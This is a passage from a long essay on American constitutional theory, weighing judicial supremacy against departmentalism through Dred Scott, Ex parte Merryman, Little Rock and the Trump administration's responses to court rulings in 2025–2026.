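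The benefit to accused people also counts against Paulsen's position. A president who refuses to carry out a punishment can use the pardon power, so he hardly needs a right to disobey. He needs one when a court has ordered him to release somebody, as Taney did in 1861. John Merryman was in an army prison although no court had convicted him. If punishment should require every branch to agree, the case that gave Paulsen's theory its name is one in which the president ought to have given way. (Lincoln had other arguments, including that a rebellion was under way.)

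Even Baude, who defends obedience to judgments, holds that a judgment binds only if the court had jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over that kind of case. The exception is reasonable, since otherwise a traffic court's ruling could annul a treaty. But a president who wants to disobey can say that the court lacked jurisdiction, and someone must then decide whether he is right. Jefferson's views would make the exception much wider. He told Jarvis that judges could not order executive or legislative officers to do their official duties. Most modern constitutional cases against the government end in an order to an official, so a president who accepted Jefferson's account of jurisdiction could promise to obey every valid judgment and still have to obey very few.

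The value of the promise also depends on how many people a judgment covers. The Supreme Court addressed this in 2025 in *Trump v. CASA*, after lower courts had blocked Trump's citizenship order nationwide. The justices held that federal courts probably had no power to protect people who had not sued, except where that was necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, remained possible. If one succeeds, a president who obeys judgments but ignores opinions has to follow the ruling for thousands of people who never went to court themselves. Without a class action, he has to follow it only for the people who sued, and the practical difference between positions (b) and (d) is as large as Neuborne feared.

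## Dred Scott and Little Rock as tests

Almost everyone who writes about the American Constitution thinks that the Supreme Court was wrong in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* and right in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Graber's *Desperately Ducking Slavery* lists both views among the premises of contemporary constitutional theory. Lincoln refused to accept *Dred Scott* as a rule for the country, and Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, refused to accept *Brown* as a rule for his state. Most people admire Lincoln for this and condemn Faubus. A supporter of judicial supremacy can easily explain what Faubus did wrong but has trouble defending Lincoln, while a departmentalist has trouble explaining why Faubus was wrong.

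### The decision of 1857

An army surgeon who owned Dred Scott took him from Missouri to Illinois, a free state, and then to a northern territory where Congress had banned slavery in the Missouri Compromise of 1820. After returning to Missouri, Scott sued for his freedom, arguing that he had gained it by living on free soil. He lost in the state's highest court in 1852 and tried again in a federal court, which could hear his claim only if he was a citizen of one state suing a citizen of another.

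In March 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Taney held that Black people, whether enslaved or free, could not be citizens of the United States. The Constitution, he wrote, had always treated them as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories, because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law.

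Paulsen (2008), in *Lincoln and Judicial Authority*, thinks both holdings indefensible but allows that Scott might properly have lost on the narrower ground that Missouri law could plausibly decide whether a man living in Missouri was a slave. Taney also did not need to discuss the territories. If Scott was not a citizen, the federal courts had no jurisdiction over his suit, so everything after that point was arguably dictum, like the famous passage in *Cooper*.

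In *Dred Scott*, Taney went further than he had to, deliberately trying to settle the question of slavery in the territories at a time when many politicians wanted the Court to do so. Weinberg (2007), in *Dred Scott and the Crisis of 1860*, reports Graber's claim that Congress and the country had repeatedly looked to Taney's Court for an answer. James Buchanan, the incoming president, lobbied northern justices to join the southern majority. Justice Robert Grier told him the result in advance, and in his inaugural address, two days before the Court announced its decision, Buchanan asked the country to accept it.

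Strict obedience to *Dred Scott* would have ended the Republican Party's main policy, which was to keep slavery out of the territories. Republicans could then have restored it only by amending the Constitution or persuading the Court to overrule itself. Nine states could block an amendment, and fifteen of the thirty-three states in 1860 allowed slavery. To give the Court a case, Congress would probably have had to pass another ban on slavery in the territories, just as Mississippi passed the abortion ban that led to *Dobbs*. Black Americans could not easily reopen the citizenship ruling either, because Taney had held that they were not citizens and so could not bring a suit like Scott's.

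### Lincoln's distinction

Lincoln was a lawyer in Illinois and a rising Republican politician when he answered Taney in June 1857. Lincoln, in his *Speech on the Dred Scott Decision*, separated two uses of a judicial decision. It absolutely determines the case, and it indicates to the public how courts will decide similar cases later. He accepted the first use entirely. Nobody, he said, had declared Scott free in spite of the decision or resisted his master's authority over him. (A son of Scott's first owner had in fact acquired him and freed him a month earlier, so this concession cost Lincoln nothing.)

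Lincoln then conceded more. He said that constitutional decisions, "when fully settled", should control the general policy of the country until an amendment changed it, and that resistance beyond this would be revolution. But he thought *Dred Scott* was not fully settled. The justices had divided, apparently along partisan lines, and the decision departed from what lawyers expected and from the steady practice of the government, and relied on untrue historical claims. A decision with some of these defects might still become settled if the Court reaffirmed it over a number of years, but Lincoln was speaking only three months after *Dred Scott*.

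Crooked Timber's *When Conservatives Cite Lincoln* (2015) takes Lincoln's 1857 speech to mean that officials could not resist the decision, only try to have the Court overrule it. Paulsen puts more weight on the words "when fully settled", which he thinks left Lincoln free to reject most of the rulings he was likely to oppose. The speech supports both readings, but Paulsen's fits better with what Lincoln told a Chicago audience in July 1858, while running for Stephen Douglas's Senate seat. Lincoln said that if he were in Congress, he would vote to ban slavery in a new territory despite the decision. He would not try to take Scott from his master, but he would resist the decision as a political rule.

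Douglas answered that the decision was "the law of the land" and that good citizens had to obey it even if they disliked it. Hartnett notes that Lincoln ridiculed him for treating the Court as if it were God. Lincoln also reminded audiences that Douglas had applauded Andrew Jackson's veto of the Bank. The comparison is not exact, as Douglas pointed out, because Jackson had declined to use a power the Court said the government had, whereas Lincoln proposed to use one the Court said it did not have. In the leaflet case, Jackson would be the president who stops prosecuting under a law the Court has upheld, and Lincoln would be the one who arrests more leafleters after the Court has struck it down.

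Douglas found it hard to follow his own rule. His policy was to let the settlers of each territory decide whether to allow slavery, but Taney had written that neither Congress nor a territorial government could exclude it. At their debate in Freeport, Lincoln asked Douglas whether settlers could still lawfully keep slavery out. Douglas said that they could, "no matter what the decision of the Supreme Court may be", because slavery could not survive without local police regulations and the settlers could refuse to pass any. This complied with the wording of the ruling but defeated its purpose, much as Congress and the agencies later did with the ruling against the legislative veto. Southern Democrats held it against him in the presidential election of 1860.

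Lincoln had another reason for not acquiescing, which the settlement argument leaves out. He feared a second decision that would forbid even the free states to ban slavery, and he thought the Court was more likely to make it if the public accepted Dred Scott. Alexander and Schauer take a mistaken ruling as given and ask whether officials should obey it. If judges watch how the public responds, obedience also affects their later rulings. Lincoln's fear may have been exaggerated, since historians doubt that there was a conspiracy of the kind he described, but the point about obedience doesn't depend on a conspiracy.

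In his inaugural address of March 1861, after seven states had seceded, Lincoln said that the Court's decisions bind the parties and deserve "very high respect and consideration" from the other branches in parallel cases. He argued that the harm from a wrong decision is bearable if it stays within one case and the Court may later overrule it. But if the Court irrevocably fixes policy on vital questions "the instant" it decides an ordinary lawsuit, he warned, "the people will have ceased, to be their own rulers". The online magazine Law & Liberty finds mild support in the address for a middle view, that a series of decisions might bind the other branches although a single one does not.

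Southern politicians used the Court's authority to justify leaving the Union. Paulsen quotes Senator Judah Benjamin of Louisiana, who said everyone would agree that South Carolina could withdraw if the Senate seated only one of its two senators. Benjamin thought the Republicans committed a similar breach by denying a right that the Court had recognised. Paulsen warns against making too much of such arguments, which southerners mixed with many other grievances. Still, the ruling did the opposite of what Buchanan had hoped, because southerners could now insist on a legal entitlement and their opponents could campaign against the Court.

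Alexander and Schauer could reply that Dred Scott would have settled the question if Lincoln's party had obeyed it, but that is true of any ruling. Their argument depends on officials accepting decisions they find not only mistaken but intolerable, and in 1857 a large part of the country did not accept this one.

### What his government did

Once in power, the Republicans acted as if *Dred Scott* had decided only Scott's case. In June 1862 Congress banned slavery in the territories, which Taney had said it could not do, and Lincoln signed the bill. According to Paulsen, the conflict with the Court's decision was not a main point of debate. The administration also issued patents to Black inventors, which it could do only if they were citizens.

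Edward Bates, Lincoln's attorney general, addressed citizenship in November 1862, after customs officials detained a schooner because its captain was a free Black man. Only citizens could command ships in the coastal trade. Bates concluded that a free person born in the United States was a citizen whatever his colour. He did not question the validity of the judgment in Scott's case or claim a right to defy the Court. He wrote that the judgment went no further than the particular objection to Scott's suit, and that the rest of what the justices had written had no authority as a judicial decision.

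Neither Lincoln nor his officials disobeyed a court order in any of these acts. If a slaveholder in a territory had sued, a judge following *Dred Scott* would probably have ruled for him, and on Lincoln's stated view the government would have had to obey the ruling in that case. The Supreme Court never had to consider the ban, which freed very few people because slaveholders had taken few slaves to the western territories. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1868 the Fourteenth gave citizenship to everyone born in the country, with narrow exceptions. Both amendments were possible only because the Union won the war.

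### Merryman's case

*Ex parte Merryman* involved a different kind of resistance, because Lincoln's officers refused to obey a judge. In April 1861, after the attack on Fort Sumter, secessionists in Maryland destroyed railway bridges and cut telegraph lines, leaving Washington nearly isolated for about a week. Lincoln authorised the army to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and Washington, so it could hold people without bringing them before a court. In May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a lieutenant in a secessionist cavalry company that had burned bridges, and locked him up in Fort McHenry in Baltimore.

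Merryman's lawyer went straight to Taney, who ordered the fort's commander to produce Merryman the next day. The commander sent an officer to say that the president had suspended the writ and to ask for time to get instructions. Taney refused the delay and sent a marshal to bring in the commander for contempt, but the guards turned the marshal away at the gate. On 28 May, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, that Merryman was entitled to go free, and that the president had a duty to enforce the courts' orders. He sent the opinion to Lincoln, who neither complied nor appealed.

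Lincoln defended the suspension of habeas corpus to Congress on 4 July. He asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted so that the government could avoid breaking that one. He then denied having broken it, arguing that the Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion when public safety requires it but does not specify who may order it, and that Congress might be unable to meet in an emergency. He did not explain why a president could ignore a judge who had rejected this argument, though Bates wrote an opinion denying that courts could give binding orders to the president.

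Paulsen argues that a president who may ignore the Court's opinions cannot consistently be bound by its judgments, and concludes that Taney forced Lincoln to follow his own position to its logical end. He also sees a practical reason for Lincoln to disobey. Taney had argued in private writings that the government could not use force to keep states in the Union, so a president who admitted a duty to obey him in May might have been ordered in June to stop the war.

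A narrower explanation of Lincoln's disobedience is that suspending habeas corpus takes away a judge's power to inquire into a detention. If the suspension was valid, Taney had no authority to issue his order, and Lincoln could ignore it without claiming a right to ignore judgments in general. But he and Taney disagreed about whether the suspension was valid. Even Paulsen thinks Taney had many excellent arguments and, apart from the crisis, perhaps the better reading. So Lincoln's best-known act of disobedience came in a case where Taney may well have been right, and those who admire Lincoln's stand against *Dred Scott* need not defend that act.

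### Little Rock

In 1955, a year after *Brown*, the Supreme Court left lower courts to supervise public school desegregation. In March 1956, 101 southern members of Congress, including the whole Arkansas delegation, signed a declaration known as the Southern Manifesto. They called *Brown* an abuse of judicial power. They said the Court had approved separate schools since 1896 and had repeatedly restated that view, and that southerners had built their way of life on it. They promised to use "all lawful means" to reverse the decision. Later that year Arkansas voters amended the state constitution to instruct the legislature to oppose the "Un-constitutional desegregation decisions" in every constitutional manner.

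The Little Rock school board had meanwhile agreed to desegregate gradually, and a federal court had approved its plan. Nine Black students were due to start at Central High School in September 1957. The night before term began, Faubus sent the Arkansas National Guard to the school, saying he expected violence, and the soldiers turned the students away. On 20 September a federal judge ordered him to stop interfering, and he withdrew the Guard within hours. When the nine entered the school on the 23rd, a mob gathered outside, and the police took the students away for their safety. President Dwight Eisenhower then sent in paratroopers and put the Guard under federal command, and the students began classes under escort.

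In 1958 the board asked to suspend the plan for two and a half years because of the disorder. The Supreme Court refused in *Cooper* and rejected the state's claim that *Brown* did not bind its governor and legislature. Faubus responded by closing the city's public high schools for a year.

Like Lincoln, the state claimed that a court's decision binds the parties to the lawsuit, that it may be wrong about the Constitution, and that other officials may act on their own reading until a court orders them to do otherwise. In a footnote, Alexander and Schauer call Meese's position substantially identical to Lincoln's and say that the same view generated much of the resistance behind *Cooper*.

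In September 1957 Faubus obeyed a judge's order addressed to him, at least by removing the soldiers, whereas in May 1861 Lincoln let one of his generals ignore an order from Taney. Anyone who judges officials only by whether they comply with orders addressed to them or their subordinates would have to rank Faubus above Lincoln in these episodes.

Eisenhower's conduct is consistent with most versions of departmentalism. He had private doubts about *Brown* and avoided endorsing it in public, but he told the country that he had a duty to enforce the federal court's orders. A president who thought *Brown* was wrong and did not consider judicial opinions binding could have sent the same troops for the same reason. But that president would have had no duty to help Black students in the hundreds of southern districts where nobody had yet sued.

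### Can an unqualified rule excuse Lincoln?

In 1997 Alexander and Schauer promised a defence of judicial supremacy "without qualification", but they also said that Lincoln was justified in not following *Dred Scott*. They argued that he had a duty to follow the Court, but that it was outweighed by the greater wrong that would have followed if the Union had lost the war.

This passage led Sherwin to object that a duty with such exceptions is not "a serious rule" and has become one consideration among others for officials.

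Their excuse also doesn't fit the dates. Lincoln rejected the decision in 1857, nearly four years before the war began, and southern senators listed this among their grievances when they left. The 1862 ban on slavery in the territories freed too few people to affect the fighting. The need to win the war might justify what he did in Merryman's case, but that case had nothing to do with *Dred Scott*. The better excuse for rejecting the decision is that slavery was a great evil and Taney's ruling would have helped to spread it, which would have been reason enough even if the South had never seceded.

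Alexander and Schauer replied in 2000 by applying the asymmetry of authority to Lincoln. The Court "was right to demand obedience from Lincoln", they wrote, and Lincoln was morally right to refuse. They argued that a person who receives a command can't hand over his own moral judgment, even if everyone would be better off if people did.

A railway has good reason to forbid drivers ever to pass a red signal, because if it made an exception for drivers who were certain that the line was clear, some of them would be wrong. If a driver whose train is on fire in a tunnel passes a red signal to reach the open air, he may have done the right thing, and the railway may still be right to keep its rule unchanged and perhaps even to discipline him. These judgments are consistent, so Alexander and Schauer have an answer to the charge of inconsistency.

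It is less clear whether they can answer Sherwin, because their theory was supposed to guide officials as well as the Court. An official who asks what to do about a ruling that seems monstrous now learns that the Court will rightly tell him to obey and that he may rightly refuse. Peabody quotes a similar footnote from 1997, according to which officials "will, and should" sometimes decide that the morally correct result is worth weakening the Court.

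In his 2026 essay, Alexander writes that he and Schauer never argued for an absolute duty to follow the Court's interpretation. He holds that rejecting it is always a wrong, but that following it may sometimes be a greater one, and that Lincoln may have had a stronger reason to refuse than to obey. Sherwin therefore seems to be right that, for an official, the duty is a weighty reason but only one among others.

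Invented numbers can illustrate the effects of such an exception. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rulings are so bad that officials ought to refuse them. An official recognises 18 of the 20, but he also mistakes 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49 rulings, for terrible ones. He therefore refuses 67 rulings, and almost three quarters of his refusals are mistakes. Alexander expects something like this, since he thinks that most acts of disobedience are morally worse than obedience would have been. Even so, the official does more good than if he always obeyed, provided that following a terrible ruling is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as refusing an acceptable one. If he misjudges 20 per cent of the acceptable rulings, that threshold rises to about eleven times.

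A ruling as bad as *Dred Scott* would pass either test. So even for someone designing the institutions, Alexander and Schauer's claim that the best rule has no exceptions isn't obvious. Their best argument against an exception is that announcing one would raise the rate of mistakes, because officials who dislike a ruling would quickly persuade themselves that it was terrible. If the Court admits no exceptions, only people with very strong convictions will disobey, and a larger share of them may be right.

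But this works only while officials believe the Court. A president who has read Alexander and Schauer knows that the Court's claim to absolute obedience overstates what he owes, and he will discount it. Alexander and Sherwin discussed the same gap in their 1994 article *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*. If officials stop believing the Court, sanctions might still make them obey. The Court could count on paratroopers against Faubus because the president was willing to send them, but in 1862 it had no comparable sanction against Congress or Lincoln, beyond ruling against the government in later cases.

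What remains of the theory still differs from Jackson's, which gave the justices' opinions only as much influence as their reasoning earned. Alexander gives weight even to a badly reasoned opinion, so an official who merely disagrees with it should follow it. Lincoln came fairly close to this strong presumption in the Court's favour in his inaugural address, which expressed very high respect for the Court in parallel cases. He and the defenders of *Cooper* disagree less about what he was entitled to do than about whether the Court should ever admit that he was entitled to do it.

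### Telling Lincoln from Faubus

A theory about who may interpret the Constitution ought to give some guidance to people who disagree about whether slavery and segregation are wrong, as Americans did in 1857 and 1957. A departmentalist who wants to excuse Lincoln and condemn Faubus should therefore not rely only on the claim that slavery and segregation were both wrong.

The obvious difference is that Lincoln spoke for the federal branches, which are equal to the Court, while Faubus was a state governor. Most modern departmentalists don't extend their theory to the states. Lincoln also took his case to a national electorate, whereas Faubus wanted one state to opt out of a rule that governed the others. This distinction doesn't depend on morality, so it can give unwelcome answers in other cases. In the 1850s Wisconsin's supreme court held the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional and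 freed an abolitionist who had helped a man escape under it. The US Supreme Court reversed it in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), in an opinion by Taney that the justices later quoted in *Cooper*. A departmentalist who relies on the difference between federal and state officials has to reject Wisconsin's position along with Arkansas's.

A departmentalist can also say that Faubus used soldiers to stop a school board from carrying out a court-approved plan, while Lincoln's rejection of *Dred Scott* obstructed no judgment. By this standard, Faubus was wrong even if *Brown* bound only its parties. Lincoln was also wrong in Merryman's case, unless his suspension of habeas corpus was valid or necessity excused him, and many departmentalists would accept that result. The difficulty is that, by the same standard, the signers of the Southern Manifesto did nothing wrong, because they proposed to use lawful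 means to reverse a decision they thought unconstitutional, as Lincoln had in 1858.

Perhaps the difference lies in who gains from the resistance. A departmentalist could extend the limit that protects accused people, and let officials give anyone more liberty than the Court requires but not less. That rule seems to permit Lincoln's ban, which freed slaves, and to forbid Faubus's use of soldiers to keep children out of a school. But Taney had held that slaveholders had a constitutional right to their property, and the ban took that right away. The ban counts as an increase in liberty only if one has already decided that the enslaved person's claim counts and the owner's does not. That decision is correct, but it is a moral judgment of the kind the test was supposed to avoid.

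Lincoln's own marks of a settled decision are more promising, since someone can apply most of them without agreeing with him about slavery.

| Lincoln's mark | *Dred Scott* in 1857 | *Brown* by late 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | No, seven to two | Yes |
| No apparent partisan bias | No, all seven in the majority were Democrats and five came from slave states | Yes, with justices from both parties and three from states that had segregated schools by law |
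| In line with the government's steady practice | No, Congress had restricted slavery in territories since 1789 | No, the Court had allowed segregation since 1896 |
| Based on true historical claims | No, free Black men had been able to vote in several of the original states | Mostly not relevant, since the Court called the history inconclusive |
| Reaffirmed over time | No | Yes, in 1955 and several times afterwards |

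*Dred Scott* fails every test and *Brown* passes most of them, so Lincoln could consistently have rejected one and accepted the other. But *Brown* looked much less settled in 1954 than in 1958, and on this approach a governor who ignored it in its first year would have had a respectable case. The tests also favour *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the pro-segregation decision that *Brown* rejected, because only one justice had dissented from it and the Court had relied on it for more than half a century. The signers of the Manifesto made the same argument. Paulsen insists that nobody can fairly read Lincoln as requiring the Court to keep *Plessy*, and finds it nearly inconceivable that he would have accepted *Dred Scott* even after several reaffirmations. If Paulsen is right, Lincoln's reasons for rejecting *Dred Scott* went beyond these tests.

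A departmentalist can therefore distinguish Lincoln from Faubus by Faubus's office and what his soldiers did, without deciding who was morally right. He can distinguish Lincoln from the members of Congress who signed the Manifesto only by degree, and has to say that they were entitled to read the Constitution for themselves but read it badly.

Alexander and Schauer also struggle to separate Lincoln from Faubus, even though they start from a rule that condemns all such defiance. Once they allow that a strong enough reason can outweigh the duty to follow the Court, Faubus can claim to have had one too. They would answer that he was mistaken, because stopping the spread of slavery justified defiance and keeping nine teenagers out of a school did not. Few people today would disagree, but people in Arkansas were disputing that very question in 1957.

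## Why officials accept a court's last word

In 1957 Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock to enforce a federal court's orders, while in 1861 Lincoln let the army ignore an order from Taney. The judges commanded no soldiers in either case, so the difference lay with the president. Alexander and Schauer hold that a constitution has authority because people accept it, and the same is true of a court's reading of it. That reading is final in practice only as long as the people who command the soldiers, run the prisons and spend the money treat it as final. These officials usually do, even when they think the judges are wrong. The settlement argument gives them a reason to, but hardly any of them have read it, so something else must explain their behaviour.

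### What presidents gain from a strong court

In his 2007 book *The Political Foundations of Judicial Supremacy*, Whittington argues that politicians built up the Court's authority because it was useful to them. Judges give a president somebody to blame, and they can do things that he can't get through Congress. In the early 1960s, for example, southern Democrats in the Senate could hold up civil rights laws that a Democratic president wanted, but not court rulings against segregation.

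To explain the exceptions, Whittington borrows an idea from the political scientist Stephen Skowronek, who divides American history into long periods, each with its own dominant coalition, principles and policies. Most presidents work within the arrangement they inherit and argue with the Court only about details. A few take office when the old arrangement is failing and try to replace it, and Skowronek calls these presidents reconstructive. Whittington's examples are Jefferson, Jackson, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. The judges they face usually owe their posts to the old coalition and go on applying its rules, which makes departmentalism useful to these presidents. Whittington told Goldsmith that a president who is getting what he wants from the Court has little reason to bother with departmentalism.

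Roosevelt was in the strongest position of the four. After the Court had struck down several of his main economic laws, voters re-elected him in 1936 by a huge margin and enlarged his party's majority in Congress. He then proposed adding up to six justices. The Senate rejected the plan, but by then the Court had begun to uphold his laws, and within a few years his appointees made up a majority of the justices.

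Dahl's 1957 study suggests that this was an unusually dramatic example of a common pattern. He looked at all 78 decisions, made over 167 years, in which the Court had held a federal law unconstitutional. About half came more than four years after Congress had passed the law, when the majority behind it might already have gone. When the Court did block a recent law on an important subject, Congress usually got its way in the end. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint two in each term.

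If Whittington and Dahl are right, officials accept the Court's last word partly because they seldom lose much by obeying. That would be a problem for Alexander and Schauer, whose argument matters most when officials stand to lose a great deal. But in 1974 Nixon handed over the White House tapes after a unanimous Court, including three justices he had appointed, ordered him to. The tapes ended his presidency within about two weeks. He may have obeyed because Congress would almost certainly have removed him for refusing. If so, the Court's word was final partly because another branch was prepared to enforce it.

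### How agencies obey

Most court orders go to agencies, and few reach the president. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), by the law professor Nicholas Parrillo, is the fullest study of how agencies respond. Parrillo read thousands of opinions, docket sheets and briefs, mostly from trial courts, and added archival research and interviews. His main finding, quoted in Executive Functions, is that the government's compliance is "imperfect and fraught", especially when a court orders an agency to do something rather than to stop. Agencies typically ask for more time or a looser order, and judges often agree, so a plaintiff who wins may spend years negotiating over the relief.

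Agencies nearly always comply with court orders eventually, but apparently not because they fear punishment. Parrillo found that judges were willing to hold agencies and officials in contempt of court, but that higher courts almost always stepped in before anyone paid a fine or went to jail, while taking care never to rule that such penalties were impossible. He concluded that contempt findings still worked because they shamed officials in front of colleagues and other lawyers who believed that officials obey courts.

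Agency officials who think a judge is wrong are still ashamed to defy her, which is good evidence that people in government treat judgments as content-independent reasons. Their compliance also depends heavily on the people around them, since shame would have little effect on an official whose superiors admired him for ignoring a judge.

Parrillo studied court orders, while *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, by Conor Clarke and Daniel Epps, describes how the executive applies the Constitution when no court has ordered anything. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that bind other agencies, and lawyers often call the office an internal court. When the president thinks a provision of a new statute is unconstitutional, his lawyers may announce a "treatment" of it, in which they object to the provision but promise to carry out its policy as far as they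 think the Constitution allows. This practice goes back to Jefferson.

The executive also gives effect to provisions it believes are void, which no court would do. Clarke and Epps's example is the legislative veto, which agencies still honour despite *Chadha*. The Defense Department has even written committee approval of certain spending changes into its own financial rules. So even in calm times the executive does not simply apply the Court's opinions.

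Clarke and Epps think these practices have, in important ways, succeeded in keeping the executive within the law. They also find that presidents and their lawyers invented many of them in the last few decades, which suggests that a president could abandon them just as quickly. In 2025 the White House largely left the Office of Legal Counsel out of preparing executive orders.

Under an executive order of February 2025, the president and the attorney general interpret the law for the whole executive branch, and their opinions are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary reading as the government's position, in court or elsewhere, without permission. The attorney general's opinions had long carried similar weight by custom, but the order also covered agencies that Congress had meant to be independent.

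The order applies the settlement argument inside one branch, because officials must follow a single interpreter whether or not they think he is right. It does not claim that the president's reading prevails over a court's. But it weakens the mechanism Parrillo described, because an agency lawyer who thinks a Supreme Court opinion plainly forbids something may not tell a judge so if the president reads the opinion differently.

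### The Supreme Court and the president, 2025–2026

President Trump carried out most of his second-term programme without new legislation. Farrier (2026), in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, counts 225 executive orders and 114 proclamations in 2025, which led to about 600 lawsuits. Whittington remarked that year that Trump had much weaker support in Congress than any of the reconstructive presidents. He doubted that the justices could safely assume Trump would obey them.

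At the hearing in *Trump v. CASA* in May 2025, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked the solicitor general, D. John Sauer, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, whether officials would follow an appeals court's precedents within its region. He answered that they generally did, but not always. He said without qualification that the government would "respect the opinions and the judgments of the Supreme Court".

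Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, discusses this answer in *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court* (Executive Functions, summer 2026). He calls the concession extraordinary because earlier administrations almost always followed the Court's opinions but avoided promising to. Taken literally, Sauer's promise amounts to position (d), that opinions bind all officials, for the Supreme Court and to something weaker for every other court. But Sauer and the justices were careful not to say whether the law required this respect or it was only prudent. The promise also did not stop the administration from defending dismissals, such as Rebecca Slaughter's, that contradicted a precedent it hoped the Court would overrule. Many administrations have challenged precedents this way.

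The promise soon mattered when, in December 2025, the Court refused to lift a lower court's order against sending the National Guard into Illinois. Four months earlier Trump had claimed the right to do anything he wanted as president, but according to Goldsmith, the administration quickly withdrew all of its domestic deployments after the ruling.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), six of the nine justices held that a 1977 statute on economic emergencies did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump was furious, but Goldsmith reports that he complied. Farrier reports that he announced new tariffs the same day under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends them. In July, as the 150 days were running out, he used another authority to announce tariffs of 10 to 12 per cent on more than 60 countries,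 which supply 99 per cent of American imports. Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court Rulings* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that treats this as part of a pattern, and HeadTopics' *Trump administration uses legal jujitsu to outmaneuver courts and win policy goals* condenses the report.

It is hard to call this defiance. The Court had decided that the 1977 act did not authorise tariffs, and section 122 plainly authorises some. A president who loses on one statute may rely on another, as many have done. Alexander and Schauer could count the ruling as a success for settlement, since everyone now acts on the Court's reading of the 1977 act. The ruling may matter less to importers, who still pay tariffs on nearly everything.

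In *Trump v. Barbara* (June 2026), the Court struck down Trump's birthright citizenship order under the Fourteenth Amendment, so the administration could not use another statute to get around the ruling. Goldsmith includes the case among the major losses that the administration has obeyed.

*Barbara* is a weaker test of judicial supremacy than it looks, because after *CASA* opponents of the order had brought a nationwide class action on behalf of the children it affected. The judgment therefore covered nearly everyone the opinion covered, so positions (b) and (d) required much the same of the president.

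*Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, gave the administration more room to act. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. The law requires him to have cause. His lawyers accepted this but argued, according to Commercial Record's *What the Supreme Court's Ruling Means for Federal Reserve Independence* (2026), that the White House could decide what counted as cause and that no court could review its decision. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, answered that this would turn a protected post into one from which the president could fire her at will. The Court let Cook stay while her lawsuit continues, because she had received neither notice nor a chance to respond. But Roberts added in a footnote, which the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort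 to fire Fed governor* (2026) reports, that nothing prevented the president from "trying again" if he provided both.

Trump tried again to remove Cook. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026) describes a White House letter of 5 August that gave her notice "Pursuant to the Supreme Court's opinion" and three weeks to reply. In October Trump appointed a committee of inquiry made up of his chief economic adviser and two other officials he had chosen. The committee planned a closed hearing for early November and later moved it to 14 December, the date given in Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyer declined the invitation in a letter released on 17 November and called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's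 Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

Trump cites the Court's opinion as his reason for sending the letter, which a president who claimed to read the law for himself would be unlikely to do. But he is also using the opinion as a list of steps towards the result the Court blocked. At Freeport, Stephen Douglas similarly accepted *Dred Scott* while proposing a way around it, though Taney's opinion had not suggested the method. Whether Trump has complied depends on whether the hearing is genuine, and a court will probably have to decide that too.

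On the day it decided *Cook*, the Court also gave Trump one of his largest victories, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That victory may be the best reason to expect him to keep obeying the Court. The ruling gives him control of more than twenty agencies only if others treat it as final, including lower-court judges and future presidents who dislike it. If he openly defied *Cook*, he would weaken his claim that others must follow *Slaughter*. Goldsmith made a similar prediction in 2025, when he told Whittington that Trump needed the Court to secure his gains.

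The administration also went to the Court when it had strong reasons to act alone. Just before the midterm elections of November 2026, it asked the justices to make California set aside about 20,000 ballots from people the administration suspected of not being citizens. The Court refused within hours, and no justice publicly dissented, according to KTVU's *Supreme Court rejects Trump administration push*.

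### Orders from lower courts

The record of compliance with other federal judges is worse. In March 2025 the government used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law, to deport more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador without giving them a chance to object. Judge James Boasberg ordered a halt while the flights were under way, but the planes continued. The government argued that his written order had not required it to bring back men who had already left American territory. Three weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that the men should have sued in a different court.

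Under Baude's account of judgments, a court's lack of jurisdiction can excuse disobedience, so the government might seem to have a defence. But the Supreme Court ruled only after the men were in prison, and if officials may ignore an order because a higher court might later set it aside, they can ignore almost any order. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, and an appeals panel set his finding aside, much as Parrillo's study would suggest. *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?* (Ansari and Meraji 2026), an article for the civil liberties group pressing for contempt, reports that the courts were still considering the question at the end of September 2026, eighteen months after the flights.

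In March 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had ruled in 2019 that it could not send him there. The Supreme Court told the government to "facilitate" his release. Nobody in the government said it would disobey, but its lawyers took the order to mean removing obstacles inside the United States, a reading so narrow that he stayed abroad for two more months. He returned in June, when prosecutors charged him with other crimes. Alexander and Schauer's regress applies to judgments too, since somebody has to interpret a judgment as well as a constitution.

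In other cases officials obey an order and then undo its effect. *This Week in U.S. Human Rights*, from Sick of This, cites a Guardian review that found immigration officers had rearrested at least 20 people in a year after a federal court released them. Sometimes officials act so fast that an order would come too late to matter. The administration demolished the East Wing of the White House in three days in October 2025 to make room for a ballroom. When a lawsuit reached the Supreme Court the next August, Sauer said that the ballroom was 65 per cent complete and too far along to stop. This was close to a literal application of Jefferson's rule that the branch that acts last may judge for itself.

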